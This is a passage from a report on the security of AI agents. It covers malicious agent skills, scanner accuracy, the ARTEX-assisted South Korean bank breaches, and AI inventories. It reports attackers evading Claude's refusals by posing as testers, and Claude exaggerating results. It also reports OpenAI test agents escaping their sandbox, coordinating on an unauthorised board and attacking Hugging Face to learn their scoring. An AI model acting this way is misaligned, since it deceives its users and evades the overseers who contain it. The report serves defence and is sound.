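Researchers also miss malicious skills that have already been removed. The December study left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. If 2% of them had been malicious, that would be 147 skills, almost as many as the later study confirmed.

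### The February campaign on ClawHub

The highest well-documented rate of outright malicious skills is 11.9%, reported in Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026). Koi, a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones.

Koi attributed 335 of the harmful skills it found to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and even ClawHub's own software under misspelled names. Each included instructions to first install a "prerequisite", which was really a program that steals passwords. VirusTotal (2026) independently analysed the Mac version, and 16 antivirus engines detected it as malicious. An identical hash confirms that this was the same file Koi had found.

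Many of the 335 were near-copies. For example, the attackers uploaded 24 wallet trackers, most with a random string at the end of the name. The count therefore depends heavily on how many copies one group uploaded. Without ClawHavoc, Koi would have found six malicious skills, about 0.2% of the marketplace. *Do Not Mention This to the User* has the same problem on a smaller scale, because one attacker made 54.1% of its 157 skills.

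By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to just under 8%. Another security company, Bitdefender, found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42.

A third company's headline figure is much less reliable. On 5 February, Snyk (2026) announced "1467 malicious payloads", equal to 36.8% of the 3,984 skills it examined. Holzbauer and colleagues describe these as skills with fairly minor flaws, such as access keys left in the text. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), gives 76 malicious cases that its researchers confirmed by hand. They counted copies separately and did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

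### Why marketplace scanners flag so many skills

In March 2026, the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. The marketplaces use different scanners, so these figures are a poor guide to which marketplace is safest. On ClawHub alone, Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of skills, while the marketplace's own flagged 41.9%.

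In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA studied 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May. ClawHub's automated review rated 37.8% of them suspicious but only 0.3% malicious. According to the paper, "suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. For example, one skill with this label controls Roku televisions and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it also accepts commands through the messaging app Telegram, which its description doesn't make clear.

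The review draws on three scanners. VirusTotal looks for known malware in the skill's files, a static scanner searches text and code for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would let an agent do. They flag very different skills:

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
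| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static scanner | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 that ClawHub rated malicious. All three scanners agreed on 468 skills, or 0.7% of the total. A marketplace that relied on any one of them would miss much of what the others find. But the final ratings came from a language model, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as the truth.

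To check the scanners' accuracy, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two people with security experience judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. A scanner based on a language model flagged 61% of the skills that these reviewers thought needed attention, while VirusTotal flagged 25% and a static scanner 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

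Those concerns included non-malicious problems such as weak privacy. The 180 skills came from only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the percentages may not hold for all of ClawHub, but they are a good reason not to treat a clean result as proof of safety.

### What the 0.52% figure means

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when considered with the rest of their GitHub repositories. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming on its own but may be reasonable in a password manager's repository. They drew 2,887 combinations of a skill and a repository from skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged. Of these combinations, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

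The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. It also excludes ClawHub, the marketplace where Koi had found hundreds of malicious skills a month earlier, because skills hosted only there have no GitHub project to compare with.

The definition is also narrow. A case counted among the 15 only if the skill matched its project and the project itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill slipped into an honest project would not have counted.

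Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could build a convincing repository. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who did something similar in July 2026. The attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and later added a malicious command to an installation guide. The repository test covered only limited extracts from the skill and its README, plus at most three other files, so it could easily have included genuine Paperclip code and missed the guide.

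Two researchers also checked a random sample of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be harmless. This supports the view that most alerts are false, but the sample is small. Even if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, close to the rate in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Its scanner catches 82.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The first column below shows the result, and the second applies the same scanner to a marketplace as badly affected as ClawHub in early February:

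| | Malicious skills are rare | During a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
| Malicious skills caught | 132 | 9,900 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 4,992 | 4,400 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 2.6% | 69% |

The 82.5% is the share of vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues' program caught in a test against human labels, so a scanner could catch a larger or smaller share of malware. The 5% is an assumption, but it is close to the 4.6% of reviewer-cleared skills that the static scanner flagged in Xiong and Zhang's test, and well below the 18.7% that the language-model scanner flagged.

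Real results look much like the first column. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found that only 157 of the 4,287 skills flagged by its first check, or 3.7%, were malicious. Using static analysis alone, the best scanner in the comparison was right about at most 1.1% of the skills it flagged.

An alert is still useful for deciding what to review. In the first column, a flagged skill is 16 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But someone has to review about 39 alerts to find each malicious skill, and the scanner misses 28 others.

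### Counts since the spring

The security company ESET (2026) analysed almost 900,000 skills between March and May 2026. It rated 25,000 as suspicious and over 3,000 (about 0.3%) as malicious. In *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, Palmer (2026) reports a significant rise in malicious skills, from about 600 to over 3,000. But ESET had scanned only 60,000 skills at the start of that period, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

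ESET's definition also includes skills that don't attack the people who install them. Some of the skills it classes as malicious are tools for breaking into other people's networks, though authorised security testers use these tools too. It also blocked a skill for assessing videos, partly because the author could later change the instructions to steal the user's access key.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate from a smaller sample of 6,309 skills on skillsmp and ClawHub, scanned in July and August. A language model read each skill's files, and its scores marked 206 skills as malicious and 132 as suspicious, 5.4% in total. Tools openly meant for offensive hacking made up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat.

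The researchers had not finished checking the flagged skills, so they give no figure for how many are false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills, about 300 of the 338 flags would be false alarms. The researchers also read in full 140 of the skills rated harmless and found no threats, so it is unlikely that more than about 2% of the skills rated harmless are actually harmful.

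These are the main counts of malicious skills, leaving out those that the researchers rated only suspicious:

| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills | How they identified malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | January | 98,380 | Ran suspects and reviewed them by hand | 0.16% |
| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | Audited all of ClawHub and checked each finding | 11.9% |
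| ESET | March to May | Almost 900,000 | Automated analysis | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | ClawHub's automated review | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | July and August | 6,309 | Scores from a language model | 3.3% |

The best estimate for a large marketplace outside a major campaign is probably a few malicious skills per thousand. This could be too low, because none of these methods reliably detects a skill that turns malicious later. The estimate also covers only skills that were public when the researchers looked, after marketplaces had removed some of the worst.

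### Downloads matter more than listings

All these studies count each skill equally, whether it has no users or thousands. Xiong and Zhang found that half of ClawHub's skills had at most 515 downloads in June, while the top 1% accounted for 21% of all downloads. One malicious skill in that top group could reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones.

Zenity (2026) found a malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs that had gone undetected for several months and reached the top 150 on a popular marketplace. By comparison, 160 malicious skills with 25 installs each would have 4,000 installs in total. Zenity found dozens of malicious skills by running them, but Zenity's *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else* says only that it tested "thousands", so readers can't calculate a rate from its results.

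The attacker who copied Paperclip drew even more downloads: these copies were the cloned skills that had reached 1.7 million by 2 August, when the marketplace removed them. Most of those installs probably came after the attacker added the malicious guide on 11 July, since the marketplace's trending list that day showed only 46,600 installs across six of the skills.

Zenity Labs found that one skill had 2,264 installs within three days of the attacker's first known activity on GitHub. Some installs may therefore have been automated, though there is no direct evidence. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software. Defenders spotted one package within two hours and the other within one hour, whereas the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks.

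Popularity is not a dependable sign of safety. Pandey and colleagues found no trend on skillsmp, where 5.8% of the skills with the fewest stars showed signs of a threat, compared with 6.6% of those with the most. On ClawHub, the rate fell from 4.6% in the least downloaded group to 2.0% in the most downloaded. But the study deliberately left out the most popular skills on both marketplaces, which matter most for exposure. None of these studies reports what share of all installs went to malicious skills, which would be a better measure of risk than the share of listings.

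### How much harm have skills done?

An install does harm only if the agent follows the malicious part. In the Paperclip case, the main skill files contained instructions to open the malicious guide only when the agent needed to install or start Paperclip, so many of the 1.7 million installs may never have triggered it. Zenity Labs recommends treating a computer as compromised if the malicious code ran, and investigating otherwise. It doesn't know how many victims there were.

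The other studies don't count victims either. They measure what skills contain or do in a test, not how many passwords attackers stole through them or how much money people lost. Koi reports that criminals rent Atomic Stealer, the Mac program in the February campaign, for $500 to $1,000 a month. They presumably expect to earn more than that, but they also spread the program in other ways, so the rent doesn't show how much they earn through skills. Estimating the harm would require records from attackers' servers or incident reports from the companies affected.

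Skills written without malicious intent can also do damage, which counts of malicious skills leave out. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half the skills in their sample could run commands on the user's computer. They rated 1,306 skills as high or critical exposure even though they found no sign of malice in them. That is four times the number of flagged skills at those levels. Nobody has counted how often these skills delete the wrong folder or send a file to the wrong person.

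## Have open models and shared tools made attacks easier?

A criminal can build an agent from the same kinds of parts that the invoice company used. The criminal is then the deployer and benefits from weak safeguards and a lack of supervision.

The main example is a series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms in September and October 2026. The attacker used a free harness with several models, at least one of them open-weight. The harness probably saved the attacker a lot of work. The contribution of the open weights is less clear, because the attacker seems to have rented the main model through a service and also used a model that is probably closed.

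### The South Korean breaches

The breaches came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. *경찰, 금융기관 해킹 정식 수사 전환…4개팀 28명 투입* (NewsTomato, 2026) lists seven with confirmed leaks: the banks Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan, the savings banks Yegaram and Welcome, and the lender Hyundai Capital. Nearly all the people affected were at Yegaram (about 40,000) or Shinhan (about 25,000). KB Kookmin reported 119 customers and Hana 89.

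On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It had traced attacks on South Korea's financial sector to one server, then to a second in Hong Kong. The attacker had left folders on both servers open to anyone on the internet. The folders' contents included settings for a program called ARTEX and histories of the attacker's AI sessions, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

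ARTEX is a harness for penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. A Chinese security engineer released it on GitHub in 2026, and in September it won a Chinese contest for attack and defence agents. It contains no model. 정 (2026) explains in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* that users connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or another model. Because the code is open, they can also change the agents' roles, tools and order of work.

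The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and used two others in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

| Model | Harness | Weights | How the attacker reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1-flash | ARTEX | Probably open | Probably through a reseller |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | Open | Not reported, but probably through a service |
| Grok 4.6 | Claude Code | Probably closed | Not reported, but a closed model requires a service |

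Two of the models are marked "probably" in the table because DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro, which is from the same family, and Grok 4.7 is closed. GLM-5.3's weights are public, but running them takes data-centre hardware that a lone attacker is unlikely to own.

The evidence for a reseller is one sentence from CrowdStrike, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). CrowdStrike said the attacker "likely" reached DeepSeek through a "likely" reseller. If that is right, the service resembled the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues audited, which often delivered a different model from the one they advertised. The attacker's settings therefore show which model the attacker requested, but confirming that this model did the work would require a separate check.

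The name Claude Code causes similar confusion. Claude Code is a harness, and this attacker had connected other companies' models to it. Several news reports say the attacker asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data, but they may be naming the wrong model. Bot Mutiny points out that the published account doesn't identify the model behind the remaining sessions. If GLM-5.3 answered the question about selling data, Anthropic may never have received the question.

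### Who did it, and how much of it

CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). In one session, the attacker asked for help writing a security researcher's CV. The personal details in it may be false, since they included an age of 26 but a birth date that would make the person 19.

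Police opened a formal investigation on 6 October with 28 investigators. *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화* (서, 2026) reports that by 9 October the team had grown to 43, including specialists in forensics and international cooperation, and that police were trying to get the foreign attack servers blocked. They had not determined whether they were looking for one person or a group. The case might move to a new agency for serious crimes, which had opened a week earlier.

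Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети научились взламывать банки?*, gives two reasons for caution. First, nobody has confirmed that all the breaches came from the same servers, so the 68,000 people affected by the whole wave may not all be this attacker's victims. Second, the logs show heavy use of AI but don't prove that ARTEX carried out every stage by itself. A person set the goals, worked in Claude Code and managed the servers.

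### A harness is as hard to recall as a model

On 8 October, ARTEX's developer announced that the project would become closed-source and receive no more updates. The developer opposed illegal use and had meant the tool for security testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The GitHub page disappeared, but adapted versions in English and Korean remained available, and the developer could not take back copies already downloaded. 김 and 최 (2026), in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*, report that observers had found ARTEX running on hundreds of servers around the world. Many of these servers may belong to honest testers.

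Nine days after the announcement, a second group began a much larger campaign with ARTEX. CrowdStrike calls this group Vapor Panda and links it to the Chinese state. CrowdStrike's report *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a commercial model that the company could not identify. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor firms.

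This campaign provides the best evidence of what the harness adds. ARTEX divides an attack between planning agents and worker agents that share their findings, so one person can direct several intrusions at once. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports a rate of over 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing. That is nearly 40 times as many commands but not necessarily 40 times as much progress, since an agent loses little by running useless ones. Trent adds that the attack methods were old.

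The attacks' success is less clear than their speed. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against attacks like these, confirmed that the group had broken into nine organisations and carried on working inside them. Trent relays comments to the press that about 70% of the targets, which would be around 140, showed some evidence of intrusion. That estimate includes cases identified with only moderate confidence, so nine is the safer figure.

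CrowdStrike concludes that the tool let a small team pursue more targets than it could have by hand, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The group had been active since 2021 and already knew how to break into networks, so the campaign is good evidence that a shared harness helps skilled attackers do more, but weak evidence that it makes beginners skilled.

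### Attacks that used closed models

Attackers were using closed models in this way before ARTEX existed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude for nearly every type of goal in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

The following month, Anthropic detected a larger espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's November 2025 account, the group connected Claude Code to MCP servers that ran mostly ordinary, open-source hacking tools. The group got round Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm carrying out authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, while people made a few key decisions. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that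 didn't work, so the attackers had to check its findings.

Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts as it found them and notified the victims. But it noticed the attacks only after they had begun, which was too late for some victims.

GTG-1002 had to connect the parts itself, but a year later the attacker in the Korean case could download a harness with the parts already connected.

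In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, with no criminal behind the attack. The test environment should have been isolated, but the agents got out through a service that supplied software packages. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

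OpenAI controlled the weights, the harness and the test, and still failed to contain its agents. Smalley describes another case, in which Australian officials said that OpenAI's agents had hacked a Medicare database with personal data on most of the country's citizens. OpenAI told the officials several weeks later, and has since changed its rules so that it notifies victims quickly.

The four main cases differ in how much open weights and shared tools mattered:

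| Case | What open weights changed | What shared tools changed | Who revealed the AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean breaches | More sellers to choose from, and probably a lower price and fewer refusals | A free download supplied the main harness | Korean investigators and CrowdStrike |
| Vapor Panda | Probably the same for DeepSeek, but the group also used a commercial model | One operator could direct many intrusions at once | CrowdStrike |
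| GTG-1002 | Nothing, since Claude is closed | MCP connected Claude to existing hacking tools | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | Nothing, as far as is known | The package service gave the agents a way out | OpenAI |

### What if the attacker had no open model?

An attacker who uses an open model doesn't necessarily need one. How much the model helped depends on what the same person could have done without it, what that would have cost, and how likely someone would have been to notice.

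Without the open model, the attacker in the Korean case would most likely have used a closed model in the same harness. ARTEX can connect to Claude and ChatGPT, and the attacker was already using Grok. GTG-1002 used a closed model for this kind of work, so an attack of some sort would probably still have been possible. The main obstacle would have been refusals. In Anthropic's simulated attack, GLM-5.3 often accepted the story that the attack was a security exercise, while Claude refused. But GTG-1002 had fooled an older Claude model with a similar story, so the likelihood of refusal depends heavily on which closed model the attacker picks.

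A person could also have attacked the banks without any model. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, Lee Hyo-jin (2026) quotes Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security, who thinks human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. This is a guess he made before CrowdStrike published its findings, and nobody has measured how long such attacks would take without a model.

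People were certainly attempting attacks already. *‘Cobalt Strike Cat’ Hits South Korean Govt Organizations and Businesses* (Apostol, 2025) describes an attacker who used freely available tools and had a list of over 1,000 South Korean domains to target. Being on the list doesn't mean a domain was breached, but the attacker evidently didn't need an AI agent to compile it. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May that intrusions into financial institutions by people at a keyboard had risen 43% worldwide in two years. The Korean breaches were also small compared with other recent leaks in the country, such as the one that affected 33 million users of the retailer Coupang.

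So AI probably made the attacks faster and spread them over more firms. It is less clear whether AI let an unskilled person carry them out. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people can now hack easily with AI "even without specialized skills". This attacker is a poor example of that if the CV is genuine, because they were a trained security researcher, and their skill is unknown if the CV is false.

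#### Cost

Nobody has published what the Korean attacker paid. The Vapor Panda campaign gives an idea of the amounts, because in one intrusion the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost $420 at an assumed price of 30 cents per million tokens, or $4,200 at $3 per million. Discounts for text the model has already processed would lower both figures.

A government can easily afford either price. The difference matters more to a lone attacker, especially one who, according to Bot Mutiny, had no specific plan to make money from the data. Cheap models may therefore help amateurs more than spies, who can already hire people.

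#### The chance of being noticed

A provider that hosts its model can compare activity across many customers' accounts. OpenAI, for example, describes a set of Korean-language accounts that were active in the same short periods, each working on a different technical task. One account might look harmless on its own, but the pattern across all of them is suspicious. OpenAI still could not independently establish who was behind them.

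The Korean attacker escaped this kind of attention, at least for a while, but this may have been due more to the reseller than to the open weights. A reseller stands between the customer and whoever runs the model. Shadow APIs sell access to closed models too, and someone who bought Claude or GPT that way would also be harder to identify, although the real provider could still see the requests and ban the reseller.

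Open weights also let a banned customer switch hosts or run the model privately. The South Korean security company Genians has found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has experimented with models on its own machines. Open weights could greatly reduce the chance of detecting a group like that. There is no sign that the Korean bank attacker worked this way.

The evidence suggests that the Korean attacker could have managed without open weights, probably with more refusals, a higher bill and a greater risk of a ban. Losing ARTEX might have slowed the attacker more, but it wouldn't have stopped them either, since Claude Code was already installed on the same servers.

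### What evidence is missing

CrowdStrike may be able to use the session histories it found to answer some of the open questions. It could count how often each model refused and check whether the attacker switched models after a refusal. If the attacker switched to GLM-5.3 only after Grok 4.6 had refused, that would be good evidence that open weights mattered. The histories might also show which model produced the commands that got into each bank, and how much the attacker had to correct.

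The reseller's records would show what the attacker spent, which model really answered, and whether anybody looked at the requests. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected signs of attacks but found no leaks. We can't say how reliable the agent was without knowing how many attempts failed, and the banks would have to supply that number.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from the records. They could build copies of the systems the attacker entered and ask three groups of similarly skilled people to break in. One group would have ARTEX and an open model, another would have ARTEX and a closed model, and the third would have neither ARTEX nor a model. The researchers could then compare how long each group took, how much it spent and how often it got in.

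The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. CrowdStrike found both ARTEX campaigns because the attackers had left files exposed. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes a similar discovery in June 2026, when the security company Hunt.io found an open folder with 2,431 files from a campaign that had breached government systems and targeted financial firms. The other well-known cases come from providers that examined their own customers or agents. A careful attacker running a model on private hardware would appear in neither group, so the public cases could greatly understate how often attackers run open models themselves.

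### The same tools in defenders' hands

ARTEX began as a tool for defenders, and the banks could have used it to test their own systems. The attacker got in through supporting networks, which have weaker security than a bank's core systems. One entry point was a service where brokers check the progress of loan applications. After the attacks, the authorities told financial firms to inspect every system that outsiders can reach and check for missing login controls. An agent that tests such systems continuously might have found the weak ones before the attacker did.

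South Korea requires financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, which has made it harder for them to use AI for defense. Lee Hyo-jin's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Financial Services Commission told parliament there was "no choice but to use AI" against AI attacks. The government is considering looser separation rules so that banks can use outside AI services for security. Banks can also run an open-weight model inside their separated networks without sending data out. The chairman gave no figures on how well either approach works.

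One of the few large measurements of defensive agents comes from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched widely used open-source software into which the organisers had inserted 70 flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of these flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA had the teams publish their systems for anyone to use.

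Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied access to their closed models for the competition, so its results are better evidence about shared tools than about open weights. The systems also had the source code, which an outside attacker often lacks. This gives defenders an advantage, but only if they install the fixes. A bank that finds a flaw in its brokers' loan service still has to repair it without interrupting the brokers' work, while an attacker who finds it with the same harness can use it at once.

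## How can a deployer find out and control what its agents run?

A deployer can only protect the agents it knows about. The invoice company planned its invoice agent, but someone in sales may have installed a coding agent with a dozen skills to tidy up spreadsheets without the person responsible for security knowing.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) counts "no governance" among the ten main risks of agent skills, meaning that individual developers install skills that nobody approves or can withdraw. *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP* (Ankerholz, 2026) lists malicious skills and compromised supply chains as critical risks. Excessive permissions, misleading descriptions, instructions that the agent fetches from outside, and weak isolation are rated high. No governance is rated only medium, along with versions that drift after approval, poor scanning, and reuse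 of a skill in a harness with different safeguards. For a deployer, it probably deserves a higher rating, because the other risks are hard to manage in a skill nobody knows about.

### Finding what is already there

Agents leave traces on a company's computers. Harnesses keep skills in known folders and list their MCP servers in settings files, and program code often contains a model's name or an access key for its provider. Trusera's *ai-bom*, an open-source scanner, searches for model names, keys, MCP settings and containers that run models. CycloneDX, which maintains a format for software inventories, has a program called cdxgen that also finds skill files and flags any with hidden characters, which can conceal instructions from a human reviewer.

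Larger companies can buy such a search. TechInformed names Cisco, Wiz and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that help track "shadow AI", AI that staff use without approval. Snyk says its product covers machines, code repositories, MCP servers and agents.

A scan of the company's computers will miss an agent on an employee's own laptop. It also identifies models by name, which can be misleading. If the sales team had used Cursor in March 2026, a scan might have found Composer 2 but not the Kimi model it was built on, and the company would have needed a provenance test or an honest supplier to find out.

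### The invoice agent's inventory

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and extensions in an AI system. A small company can start with a table:

| Component | How the company identifies it | What it can reach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Hash of the weight files, plus the base model the consultancy named | Nothing directly | Only the company |
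| Harness | Version and hash | Everything its user account can open | The volunteers, through updates |
| Accounting server | Web address and a saved copy of its tool list | Supplier and order records | The vendor, at any time |
| Mail-and-files server | Version and hash | Invoice mailbox and shared folders | Its developer, through updates |
| Invoice-extraction skill | Hash of the folder | Whatever its script can open | The hobbyist, through updates |
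| Tax-check skill | Hash of the folder | Supplier records and shared folders | The accountancy firm, through updates |
| Supplier-query skill | Hash of the folder | Shared folders and outgoing email | A pseudonymous account, through updates |
| Standing instructions | Date and a saved copy | Nothing directly | Only the company |

If someone reports a flaw in the mail-and-files server, the company can check the list to see whether it runs the affected version and which mailbox is at risk, instead of searching every machine.

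The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a much longer list in May, with about 50 items that an inventory of an AI system should contain. They include each model's hash, licence and predecessor, the datasets used to train it and the outside services the system calls. The list is voluntary. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies, adds a useful rule that whoever compiles the inventory should state whether a missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld. The consultancy might not know what went into the base model, but it knows which invoices it used for fine-tuning, and the company could take a refusal to disclose them into account.

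### What the standard formats can record

Most software inventories use one of two formats, OWASP CycloneDX or SPDX, and both can describe models. CycloneDX has supported AI since version 1.5, released in June 2023. SPDX has one section, or profile, for a model's architecture, training, performance and dependencies, and another for the sources and quality of datasets.

Skills and prompts fit less well. The G7 list has places for outside services and for "tools used by the AI system", but none for a skill or a prompt. The group considered an item for how much an agent may decide by itself, but left it out. CISA's guidance adds nothing specific to AI and lets authors omit files that aren't code, although they may include security-relevant ones such as settings files. So the invoice company could follow the guidance and list `extract.py` but not the SKILL.md file, which contains the agent's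 instructions for when to run it.

Companies that make inventory software have filled the gaps in different ways. Firmis' *CycloneDX BOM Reference* records an MCP server as a service, while Mend's *The AI Bill of Materials Report* records it as generic data or a software file. A company that combined the two inventories could easily count one server twice. Mend also exports a hash of each prompt instead of the text. This keeps confidential instructions private, but a reader can tell only that a prompt has changed, not how.

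Better formats are being developed. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* is an unfinished proposal for an "agent bill of materials" that uses a finance agent as its example. The page for the SPDX version is marked "help wanted". SPDX began testing version 3.1, which has a new profile for services, in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) still listed security for AI agents as work for the next test version. CycloneDX 2.0, announced for autumn 2026, would go furthest. OWASP CycloneDX says it can record which tools an agent may call, where a person must approve, and what the agent has actually done.

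It is hard to say how many organisations keep such inventories. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) describe the practice as nascent. They know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI inventories internally, but this evidence is anecdotal. They attribute the slow start partly to the lack of an agreed minimum for what an inventory should contain. Without one, customers don't know what to request, and suppliers may collect too little data or a lot of data that doesn't help anyone manage risk.

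### How quickly the list goes out of date

Only the company can change its model files and standing instructions, but outsiders can change the other six components. Suppose each of the six has a 10% chance of changing in any week, independently of the others. The chance that none has changed is 0.9⁶, or 53%, after one week and 0.9²⁴, or 8%, after four. At that rate, a list that the company updates once a quarter would almost always contain at least one error.

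If the company pins the harness, the mail-and-files server and the three skills, only the accounting server can change without its consent. The chance that the list is still right after four weeks then rises from 8% to 66%. These percentages are rough, because the 10% is only an assumption and updates often come in groups.

CISA wants a new inventory with every software update, but concedes that online services change so often that this could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague considered the inventory checks the EU requires already obsolete because of the heavy use of generative AI. That seems too pessimistic for a small, pinned agent like the invoice company's, but it is a fair criticism of any manually written inventory for agents that install their own software.

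The harness could compare the accounting server's tool list with the saved copy at the start of each session. This would catch a new tool or an edited description, but not a change to the server's code that leaves the list the same.

### What a signature proves

To sign a skill, a publisher calculates the folder's hash and encodes it with a private key that only the publisher should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this folder and that nobody has altered it since.

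A valid signature is not evidence that a skill is safe. The publisher of money-radar, the skill that steered users towards its own referral links, could have signed it, and the signature would have been valid. Someone who steals a publisher's key can also sign skills. Badhe and colleagues describe another attack, in which the attacker replaces a repaired skill with an older version that still has the flaw. The old version's signature is still valid, so the harness must also check that the version number never goes down.

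An inventory can also be signed, with the same limits. CISA points out that the signature confirms who signed the list and that the list is intact, but its accuracy and completeness need separate checks.

Pinning a skill to a plain hash is simpler and needs no key, but it works only if the harness checks what it received against the hash, which the agents with the Plugin4Shell flaw failed to do. Pinning a file also doesn't pin what the file refers to. The skill in AIR's experiment kept the same hash throughout because only the web page it pointed to changed. To pin the page too, the company would have to save a copy and edit the skill to use it.

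Model files need their own check because some developers distribute them in Python's pickle format, which can run code on the computer that opens the file. Vuksan (2026), in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, describes malicious models that his company, ReversingLabs, found on Hugging Face in early 2025. The site's scanner missed them because the attacker had packed them in a type of archive it couldn't open. Vuksan criticizes AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, for treating scans of model files for malicious code as supplemental and for a supplier-vetting requirement that extends only to the model provider. An agent could therefore meet the standard even if nobody had scanned its weights or vetted the hobbyist who wrote its skill. ReversingLabs sells this kind of scanning, so Vuksan has an interest in making it compulsory, but the gap does affect anyone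 who downloads weights from strangers.

### An internal catalogue

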